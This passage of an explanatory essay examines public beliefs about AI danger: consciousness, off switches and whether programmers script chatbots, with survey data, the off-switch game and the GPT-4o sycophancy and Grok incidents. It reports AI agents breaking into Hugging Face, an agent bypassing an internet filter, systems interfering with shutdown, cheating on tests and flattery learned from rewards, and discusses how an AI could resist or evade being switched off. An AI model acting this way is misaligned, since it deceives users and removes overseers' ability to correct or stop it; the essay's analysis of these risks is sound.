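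Some evidence also counts against the idea that most people think AI must be conscious to be dangerous. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, the public leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control within ten years, but leaned against expecting it to become conscious or to consider humans a threat. If people thought AI had to become conscious or hostile before it could escape, they should have rated consciousness or hostility at least as likely as escape. However, each person rated only some of the statements, so the averages come from partly different people. Among the Americans who rejected the statement on extinction in 2023, only 5% objected that AI lacked the sentience, intelligence or independence to be a danger.

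Many people seem to associate consciousness with danger, and fewer seem to think AI must be conscious to be dangerous, but the evidence is indirect. The evidence about malice is even weaker, because the Corion experiments did not vary whether the AI was hostile.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A researcher could settle much of this with four versions of a short story about an AI system that runs a region's water supply. The system has learned to keep its performance score as high as possible, it controls the pumps and can copy itself to other computers, and engineers plan to replace it next month. These details would stay the same in every version because they give the system a goal, some ability and access.

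Half of the readers, chosen at random, would learn that the system has feelings and experiences, and the other half that it has none. Half of each group would then learn that it aims to harm people, and the rest that it has no wish to harm people but gives no weight to their safety. Everyone would then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the system is to do something that kills people. The table shows the pattern of answers to expect from people with different beliefs.

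| Belief | Conscious, hostile | Conscious, indifferent | Not conscious, hostile | Not conscious, indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger requires consciousness | High | High | Low | Low |
| Danger requires hostility | High | Low | High | Low |
| Danger requires both | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Danger requires neither | High | High | High | High |

The last column is the most informative because it covers the kind of system specialists usually have in mind, one that feels nothing and wishes nobody ill. A person who rates that system as safe disagrees with specialists about what makes AI dangerous. Specialists might still rate the hostile versions as somewhat more dangerous, since a system that aims at harm will presumably do more of it than one that causes harm as a side effect.

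The third column will puzzle some readers, who may think that nothing can be hostile without feelings, so the story should describe an aim rather than an emotion. The researcher should also ask everyone afterwards how much the system could feel, plan and decide for itself, because the Corion experiments suggest that readers will fill in whatever the story leaves out.

The effects on perceived threat in the first two Corion experiments were about 0.3 standard deviations. The study would need about 350 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the conscious and unconscious versions. It would need about 1,400 to show whether hostility matters more when the system is conscious, which is what separates "requires both" from the other rows.

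Averages could also mislead. If half of the sample thought danger required consciousness and the other half thought it required hostility, the four averages would be high, middling, middling and low, a pattern that matches no row in the table. So the researcher should finish by asking each person directly whether an AI with no feelings and no ill will could cause a catastrophe, and why.

### VanRullen's argument that the two are distinct

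VanRullen (2025) argues in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* that consciousness would not in itself make AI more dangerous. He defines existential risk as the threat from a system that has both the capability and the objective, directly or indirectly, to eradicate humanity. He concentrates on misalignment and sets misuse aside.

One explanation is that people confuse consciousness with intelligence. Cleverer animals seem to have richer inner lives, so people expect AI to become conscious as it becomes more capable. But intelligence can be defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, while consciousness is what it feels like to be something. In theory, a system could be highly intelligent without being conscious at all, or the reverse.

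To show whether an AI's danger comes from its intelligence or its consciousness, VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an AI conscious without changing its intelligence. Waving it over a weak system would produce a weak system that is conscious, perhaps on the level of a cockroach or a mouse, and it is hard to see how that could end the world. He quotes a similar thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If you have analysed a program and found that it will destroy humanity, learning that running it will also create a conscious mind gives you no reason to change your prediction.

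VanRullen rates current AI systems low on both intelligence and consciousness. Many people would dispute the rating for intelligence, especially since the break-in at Hugging Face, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If AI is more capable than he thinks, the danger is nearer, but it still doesn't come from consciousness. He also accepts that he could be wrong about consciousness. If today's chatbots are conscious, he observes, human extinction can't be a direct result of AI consciousness, because we are still here.

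The weak point of the thought experiment is that the wand changes only what the system feels, whereas in animals feelings affect behaviour. An animal in pain tries to make the pain stop. If an AI system dreaded being switched off, it might want to survive for its own sake as well as for the sake of its task, which would give it a second reason to resist. Russell's example avoids this problem by stipulating what the program will do, which nobody can yet do for a real system.

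VanRullen accepts that consciousness could indirectly affect the risk in two main ways. One is that a conscious AI might feel empathy, and so be less inclined to hurt people than a system that merely follows its training. At least two companies say they are pursuing artificial consciousness partly for this reason. VanRullen says only that this effect is conceivable, but notes that humans are conscious and have created most of the existential threats so far.

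The other possibility, which he calls "conscious supremacy", would raise the risk. Some abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thoughts, may depend on consciousness. If so, developers could not build a superintelligence without making it conscious, deliberately or by accident, and only conscious systems could become capable enough to threaten humanity. The lay belief that a dangerous AI must be conscious would then be true in practice, but the danger would come from the AI's abilities, so people who expect it to become conscious and resent us would be right about consciousness for the wrong reason.

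Nobody knows whether conscious supremacy is true, but there is slight evidence that experts doubt it. Caviola and Brad Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise about "digital minds", meaning conscious computer systems with at least a human capacity for welfare. The median estimate was a little below a 30% chance that the first digital mind would arrive before artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board). If general intelligence required consciousness, the first conscious systems could not arrive after it. Most of the experts therefore seem to expect very capable AI without a humanlike inner life, although some may have been picturing a fainter kind of consciousness that the definition excluded. Caviola also thinks the survey's definition of general intelligence was not precise enough.

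VanRullen also mentions a case in which the system is conscious and people refuse to believe it. They might treat it as a tool and make it suffer, and it could turn on them because of the mistreatment. Both hatred and consciousness would contribute to the danger in this case. It is the closest his essay comes to a film plot, and he offers it as a reason to take AI welfare seriously.

### False reassurance and misplaced fear

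People who hold this belief can wrongly conclude that a system is safe because they are sure it has no mind. Many chatbots deny being conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, when asked whether it was conscious, began its answer with "No" and said it had no feelings or inner life. Comșa thinks such answers probably reflect how developers have trained the models rather than any genuine self-assessment. Even if the answer is true, it is no evidence about what the system will do when its goals differ from its developers' goals. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could explain most of what the agents did from their tasks and messages, without deciding whether the agents felt anything.

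People who hold this belief are most likely to be reassured by a system that is competent and dull. Kang and colleagues showed Korean participants 99 passages written by Claude 3 Opus and asked how conscious each one made the AI seem. Passages in which the AI reflected on itself or expressed emotion raised the ratings, and passages that displayed a lot of knowledge lowered them. People who judge danger by signs of consciousness would therefore tend to underestimate a program that quietly manages a company's servers, because it gives few of those signs however much access it has.

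People can also overestimate the danger of a system because it seems alive. In 2022 a Google engineer announced that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was testing, was sentient, after it had discussed emotions and self-awareness with him. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Google and the scientific community rejected the claim. A chatbot that talks about its fear of death may alarm people, but it has little opportunity to escape anyone's control if it can only produce text for one user. Fear of sentient AI could also shape the law. A ban on sentient AI would leave developers free to build any system they could plausibly describe as unfeeling, and no agreed test for sentience exists to check that description.

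An AI that seems alive can also make people reluctant to harm it, rather than afraid of it. In another experiment that Caviola described to PRISM, Americans talked with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious and to suffer. They could then press a button up to three times to "harm" it, earning five cents each time. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet on average they pressed the button only about 1.4 times. Some explained that they didn't think it could suffer but didn't want to be the type of person who would do that. People like them might also hesitate to shut down a misaligned system that begged them not to, even if they were certain it felt nothing.

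## The belief that a dangerous AI can be switched off

Even a person who hesitates to shut down a chatbot that begs for its life assumes that the shutdown would work. There is a good argument for that assumption. AI systems run on chips in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. Unlike a virus, which can spread through a city without anyone's help, a program stops as soon as its computer loses power, however clever it is. On this view, people don't need to outwit the system or understand its goals, because they start out in control of its power supply.

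The idea dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave the talk *Can digital computers think?* on the BBC's Third Programme. He mentioned keeping machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the remark and asks how difficult it would be to carry out "Turing's idea".

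Turing, though, was explaining why people dislike the thought of a thinking machine, not proposing a safeguard. In the full text of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the sentence begins "Even if we could", and he goes on to say that humanity would still feel humbled. He compared the humiliation to being superseded by pigs or rats. He took the possibility of machines superseding us seriously, calling it "remote but not astronomically remote", but he did not discuss whether cutting the power would work.

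### How common the belief is

Evidence on this belief is thin, because pollsters have mostly asked whether people want an off switch, not whether they think one would work. The best-known figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June and found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. Support was nearly as high among Republicans (83%) as among Democrats (88%), but lower among voters under 35 (74%).

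A voter might agree with the demand for an off switch because she thinks companies can already shut a dangerous AI down and the demand seems obvious, or because she fears they can't. In the same survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, so at least 70% agreed with both statements. Most people who want an off switch therefore don't seem to take control for granted. But the institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with these statements, a format that tends to raise agreement. Most of its policy questions instead offered a choice between two options.

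Engagious (2026), an opinion-research firm, tested messages about AI risk in August and found one that worked with men and women on both sides of politics. That message included a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, but it also covered jobs, harm to children and the break-in at Hugging Face, so its success doesn't show what people thought of the switch.

Evidence from people's own words is limited. Of those who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction, 8.8% said AI would stay under our control. One person who told Rethink Priorities they couldn't see why somebody wouldn't just shut the computer off also said, "I admit I don't fully understand AI." That person sounds unsure rather than firmly convinced, and a good explanation might have answered their question.

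Some experts share this intuition. About a third of Field's respondents agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, a statement he based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon rated the statement 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Confidence in the off switch may make people less cautious, or people who are keen on the technology may be more willing to believe it has one.

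Some people believe almost the opposite. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* collects comments from readers who think it is too late to stop AI. "It's an international arms race and the knowledge is out there," one wrote. These readers chose to comment, so their comments don't show how common the view is. They were also talking about AI as a whole, and a person could consistently believe that any particular AI system can be switched off but that nobody can stop the world from building more.

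### Where the belief is right

Developers stopped or restricted their own systems several times in 2026. In April, according to the AI Policy Institute, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, only to a vetted group of partners working on defence. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the break-in at Hugging Face it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

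OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use in which they could operate tools.

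These cases count against the view that companies will never stop. They also support the practical part of the intuition that a dangerous AI can be switched off, since OpenAI could halt the training without anyone forcing their way into a data centre. But the conditions were favourable, because the training ran on computers OpenAI controlled, one company could make the decision, and no hospital or bank depended on a model that was still in training.

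The summer's pause also came too late to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI discovered it only after the damage was done. Switching the agents off could still prevent another attack.

### What has to happen before anyone pulls the plug

The AI Policy Institute did not tell voters what kind of off switch it meant, but its report describes three kinds of control that researchers discuss. The first is control over who gets the specialised chips needed to train and run the most advanced systems. The second is the developer's power to cut off customers' access to a model already in use or to disable some of its abilities. The third, which is presumably what most people picture, is control of the data centre's electricity, network connection and doors.

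All three need people to use them. *The Off Switch*, a set of slides by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lists several difficulties with shutting down an AI agent. It may be expensive, it may be hard to tell whether a shutdown is necessary or to carry one out, and the agent may act to prevent it. Only the last difficulty is unique to AI. Operators of a dam or a chemical plant would face the others too, and those are enough to prevent a shutdown even if the AI does nothing to protect itself.

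**People have to notice in time.** The woman in the invented interview was sure that "somebody would notice". The OpenAI staff who received the alert in June noticed something and had a working switch, but saw no reason to use it. A system that behaved well whenever it was tested would give its operators even less reason to switch it off.

**They have to agree to act.** Somebody with authority has to order a shutdown, and Americans disagree about who that should be. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 16% thought the companies should, and about a third chose neither. Blocking a release is also easier than shutting down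 a system that millions of people already use. Two rivals might both prefer to stop but keep going because each fears the other won't, which is what the woman expected the army to do.

**Switching off an AI means stopping every copy.** A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run it. If the developer keeps the only copy, it can cut off every user at once. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and then each person running the model would have to shut down their own copy. A system that could break into other companies' computers might also be able to copy itself there, and cutting the power in one building would not stop the copies running elsewhere.

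**The people in charge have to be able to bear the loss of the system.** A city can turn off its electricity, but very few mayors would do it on a suspicion of danger. If an AI system schedules a hospital's operations or balances a power grid, the people in charge have to weigh the certain, immediate loss from shutting it down against a danger they may not be able to prove. They could prepare by keeping staff who can do the work by hand, but that removes much of the saving that led them to adopt the system.

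These conditions can also work against one another, so the claim that "we can just turn it off" may be true only until there is a reason to do it. Early on, a system is easy to switch off, but there is little sign that anyone should. By the time the signs are clear, it may be running in many places and doing work that people can't easily take back.

### Why a system with no survival instinct might resist

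An AI system can have a reason to keep its off switch out of reach even if it is indifferent to its own existence. Many people would say that a machine won't resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to fear death, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a published version of this argument. They reply by quoting their co-author Stuart Russell, who wrote that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on is an instrumental subgoal, which means that a robot has to do it to achieve the goal it was given, such as fetching coffee.

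The researchers wanted to know whether a robot could instead have a reason to leave the switch alone. They described the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot has a plan and moves first, with three choices:

- It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling the switch or getting round the person in some other way.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
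- It can switch itself off.

The score measures how good the outcome is for the person, and switching the robot off scores 0. The robot tries to make the score as high as possible, but it isn't sure what the person wants because she can't write down everything she cares about in advance.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The table gives the expected value of each choice, which is the average score if the same situation came up many times.

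| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring is better than acting by 4 points, which is the expected loss (0.4 × 10) that the person prevents by stopping bad plans. A robot that wants good outcomes for her has reason to defer even if it does not value obedience, because if she presses the switch, it learns that the plan was bad.

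Real people make mistakes, so let *e* be the chance that she judges a plan wrongly, whether it is good or bad. When she blocks a good plan, the robot loses the 10 points it would have earned, which lowers its average score by 0.6 × 10 × *e*, or 6*e*. When she allows a bad one, the average falls by another 4*e*. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 points for acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If she is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 5. If she decides by tossing a coin, it is worth 1, and the robot does better by ignoring her.

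The robot's confidence that the plan is good matters just as much. In the next table, the stakes stay at +10 and −10, and only this probability changes.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if her error rate is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | below 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | below 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | below 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | (never better) |

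With equal stakes, the robot gains by deferring only if the person makes mistakes less often than it expects to by going ahead. Once it is certain that the plan is good, it can learn nothing from her decision. A perfect judge would approve the plan anyway, so deferring to her is worth the same 10 points as going ahead, and deferring to someone who makes mistakes at rate *e* is worth 10 − 10*e*. The robot then has no reason to keep the switch, although it still fears nothing and wants only what is good for her.

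The calculation uses the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the robot is certain that a disastrous plan is worth +10, it will bypass the switch when the switch is most needed.

Even a robot that is confident in its plan has a strong reason to let people check the plan first if the robot takes a small chance of disaster seriously. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −500. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.9, while deferring to a person who always judges correctly has an expected value of 9.9. Deferring is still better as long as the person is wrong less than about a third of the time.

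### How far the game applies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should not always defer to people. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Most people would agree, but the example is uncomfortable because a very capable system might treat adults in much the same way.

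Designers also can't solve the problem by making a system as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would not know which plans to propose. The researchers calculated that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. A company that made its AI agents easier to switch off in this way would therefore be selling a less useful product, and its customers might prefer a more confident one.

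Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original paper treats the person as an irrational player and works out the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions. These include a bell curve for the robot's beliefs about the plan's value and a formula for human error in which people rarely go wrong when much is at stake. These are fair criticisms of the original results on error-prone people. The result for a person who always judges rightly doesn't depend on a bell curve. The example above doesn't either, but its single error rate for every decision is no more realistic.

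Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the plan is worth only by waiting for the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide whether to go ahead.

A more serious problem for anyone hoping to use the result is that the game assumes the robot's goal is to give the person what she wants, even though it doesn't know exactly what that is. A misaligned system doesn't have that goal. If a system had learned to maximise a test score, it would learn from her use of the switch only that she disapproves, and her disapproval has no bearing on the score. It could be very unsure what she wants and still have no reason to let her stop it. The game shows what developers would have to achieve for a system to accept being switched off, but not how to train one that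 way.

It also models an ideal planner, and nobody has shown that today's AI systems weigh their options this way. In controlled tests, some AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a tendency to protect themselves or only that the systems put finishing the task ahead of an instruction to stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The comparison is unfair to the lay view in one respect, because Go players start with almost equal positions, whereas people start with control of the computers, the electricity and the building. If a system were confined to a single machine that its operators watched closely, anyone willing to unplug it could probably do so, however well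 it planned. An agent with passwords, money and access to other companies' servers would have many more ways to avoid being switched off, and people would have given it most of them to make it useful.

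## The belief that programmers decide what an AI says and does

Some people see little need for an off switch because they think an AI system can do only what somebody programmed it to do. They may think a chatbot follows a script of answers or rules that programmers wrote, or that it looks answers up in a database. People with a looser version of this belief accept that AI may work in some complicated way, but think it contains only what its makers put in, so whatever it does reflects their wishes or mistakes.

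Someone who thinks an AI follows a script will blame a bad answer on whoever wrote the script, while someone who thinks it looks up answers in a database will assume the answer is probably right.

### What people say about how AI works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults basic questions about AI. Mishra (2026) analysed their published data in *How do people think AI works?* While 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

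| Question | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
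| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

The 6% may be mostly careless clicks, since about as many people said that chatbots mainly play video games. The other wrong answers are too common to dismiss as carelessness. Regular users did no better than anyone else on the second question, with 27% choosing guessing and 44% choosing the database.

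The poll also found that 51% knew AI can make things up. Only 28% chose guessing, so at least 23% must have known this while believing that chatbots rely on a database, a script or a hidden human, none of which explains it well.

People talk more about learning when they can use their own words. Alizadeh, Stevens and Esau (2021), in *I Don't Know, Is AI Also Used in Airbags?*, report 50 interviews in Germany that began with the question of how the person would explain AI to a friend. They wanted to update a 1991 study by the AI researcher Roger Schank, who had distinguished four ideas of what makes a machine intelligent: making connections nobody anticipated, turning experts' knowledge into rules, doing something no machine had done before, and learning by itself.

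Thirty years later, interviewees said little about experts' rules. Half of them brought up learning without being asked how AI learns, and one explained that a computer learns what a cat looks like from a million pictures. But many described AI as a machine that carries out a pre-programmed task for its developers. "AI is dependent on the implementation of the programs," one said. Others thought AI already makes decisions without needing humans.

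People's expectations also depended on the object. Asked about a door with AI, half of the interviewees expected it to open and close automatically, which ordinary shop doors have done for decades. Asked about a bank account with AI, they most commonly expected it to make decisions, and one person imagined a customer losing a loan because of it. The same person may therefore think of AI as a fixed mechanism in one case and as a decision-maker in another.

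Students on a university course interviewed people they knew, so the sample was well educated and had an average age of 28. That may explain why learning came up so often. In the American poll, the youngest adults did best on the question about learning, while older people tended to say that programmers wrote the rules. The German interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed.

In interviews led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Jensen and colleagues found that both experts and members of the public saw AI as something people make and use. This view came up when participants discussed ethics, and experts could hold it without misunderstanding the technology. The interview questions covered what AI is used for, whether participants trusted it and what "ethical AI" meant to them, but not how a system arrives at an answer. The study is therefore better evidence of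 whom people hold responsible than of whether they think programmers script an AI's answers.

Even people who do technical work can believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) reports that some scientists who write code with chatbots misunderstand how the chatbots produce answers. A scientist who thinks that ChatGPT searches a software manual, as Google might, has little reason to check the manual. In interviews for *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), several users described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data from the internet, though they also mentioned prediction.

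### How a language model comes to say what it says

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, produces text in small pieces, each roughly a word long. It calculates how probable every possible next piece is, given the text so far. The software picks one of the more probable pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over several words after "My favourite colour is". The software usually picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

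Developers first train the model to predict text. An automatic process gives it a passage from a book or a website, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make that word more probable. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word, so the error is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. Over a vast number of passages, the model picks up grammar, facts, styles and opinions because these help it predict. Developers choose the text, the size of the model and the training procedure, but not each thing the model picks up.

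A model at this stage can continue a text, but it does not reliably give helpful answers to questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, in which the company trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Developers decide what goes into the examples, but they can only influence how the model will answer questions the examples don't cover.

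The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, is safe and pleases users. Developers choose these signals and how much each one counts, but they don't write the highly rated responses, and the model may find a way to score well that nobody anticipated.

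Developers add written instructions last. When somebody types a question, the company's software puts a text called the system prompt in front of it, usually out of the user's sight. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that changing this text can quickly alter how an AI behaves without a full update. Developers choose every word of the prompt, but the model continues it as text rather than executing it as code, and its response depends on its training.

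| Stage | Developers choose | Developers only influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting text | The text, the model's size and the procedure | Which facts, styles and opinions it picks up |
| Copying examples | The sample responses | How it answers questions unlike the examples |
| Training on ratings | The reward signals and their weights | Which habits turn out to score well |
| Instructions at run time | The words of the system prompt | How it responds to them in a given conversation |

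A chatbot also needs ordinary software, which passes on the user's message or fetches search results. People write that code in the conventional way, and it can contain conventional bugs.

Some of the wrong answers in the Searchlight poll are partly true. People do write sample answers, and developers do write rules into the system prompt. Many chatbots can now search the web, and someone who has seen one do so might reasonably choose "looking up" from a short list.

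The "correct" answer leaves out the ratings, which matter a great deal in the specialists' account of misalignment. Someone could correctly say that a chatbot guesses the next word, yet conclude that it is a kind of autocomplete and could never pursue a goal. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans understand how an AI could do something its makers never intended.

### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

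On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI says nobody wrote an instruction to flatter. The Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

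A calculation with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total score is 0.9 − 0.6*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above 0.4.

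| Weight on approval (*w*) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Suppose that the weight starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead. Together they raise the weight to 0.5, and training starts to reward flattery, although neither team asked for it. The real update was more complicated because it also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. But in its early assessment, OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that the combination may have tipped the model toward flattery.

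OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. Users' fondness for agreeable answers had probably distorted the trial, as it had distorted the training.

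The repair is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI follows a script. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. The model itself contained no flattering lines that OpenAI could delete, so the company restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is almost the only source on what happened in training, and a cynic could suspect that the company wanted a chatbot people would enjoy too much to leave. It chose to reward users' approval and overruled its testers' doubts. Those decisions show that it was careless about a foreseeable side effect, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone wanted ChatGPT to encourage people's anger.

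### The Grok posts of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better example for people who think that programmers decide what an AI says. It answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had unexpectedly reactivated outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The company concluded that these instructions had led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to echo hate speech already in a conversation.

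Somebody had written those lines, and xAI removed the outdated code that brought them in, which fits the belief that programmers script what an AI says. But none of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. If xAI had written a script, it could have found the cause by reading it. Instead, it had to experiment to find out which of its instructions were responsible, including by removing some to see what changed.

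KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as calling the cause of the posts "independent of the underlying language model". That may be fair if xAI meant it had not changed the model, but it would be misleading if xAI meant the model played no part, since the instructions could produce those posts only through what the model had learned. A different model might have stayed polite under the same instructions.

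*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on probably all contributed. A few days before the posts, xAI had also added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line was not among the three the company blamed. xAI's explanation deserves some caution, because blaming old code that came back by accident is less embarrassing than blaming an instruction the company had recently added on purpose.

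In a second problem that month, xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering when people asked what it thought about something. According to an xAI explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said on the subject. This behavior looked even more like the result of a secret order than the first problem did, and an obvious guess is that Musk had told someone to build it in, but xAI's explanation involves no such order.

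xAI added an instruction that responses must come from Grok's own independent analysis. The AI news site The Decoder (2025) reports that the company also said this was not the policy it wanted and it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Outsiders can read the instructions xAI publishes but can't inspect Grok's training, so they have no easy way to rule out a hidden motive.

Grok 4 had a similar problem. It has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral joke about "MechaHitler". Developers told it to avoid such searches, and Willison notes that they later had to add "even when asked".

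Owners can and do push a chatbot's politics in a particular direction. The Decoder describes tests by the New York Times, which found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Simple changes to the system prompt accounted for most of the shifts. But Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Musk had publicly promised to fix what he saw as its deference to the established media, so those answers would probably have moved too if programmers could simply decide what it said.

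### Bugs, secret intentions and trained behaviour

People who believe that programmers control AI are right that its makers are responsible for it. A man who trains a guard dog by rewarding aggression is to blame if it bites the postman, even though he didn't decide that it should. OpenAI accepted something like this when it wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". The belief may also keep people from excusing a company too easily. Someone might do that if they think, as some of the German interviewees did, that AI already makes its decisions independently of humans.

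They are also right that instructions matter. A few sentences can change, within hours, how a chatbot talks to millions of people, so it makes sense to ask who wrote them and why.

The belief misleads people when an AI system does something nobody asked for. If the system contains only what its makers put in, either somebody made a programming error or somebody secretly wanted the result. People who suspect an error will expect the company to find the bad line and delete it, while those who suspect a secret intention will look for the culprit. A programming error explains Grok's posts about Hitler fairly well, though it leaves out the model's role. Neither explanation fits the flattery well, which seems to have come from several choices that each looked sensible.

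Companies can encourage the first explanation. Engadget reported that Grok's account told users xAI had "fixed a bug". A reader could easily take this to mean that the danger came entirely from old code and ended when that code was removed.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people reacted to nonsense from ChatGPT. People who had studied computer science or used such models heavily treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, found it uncanny and became more generally afraid of AI. Perhaps the novices had never believed that programmers script ChatGPT's answers, or perhaps they stopped believing it when an answer surprised them.

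The experienced users are sensible to treat a chatbot's garbled sentence as an error. But dismissing every surprise as an error could be a bad habit with a system that competently pursues the wrong thing, because users may not ask what the training rewarded.

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and fixing the impossible test tasks would not have removed the habit of cheating that training had reinforced. Someone who thinks that AI does only what its makers put in would miss this, because they would look for the person who ordered the attack or the faulty line of code that caused it.

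## What using chatbots does to people's picture of AI

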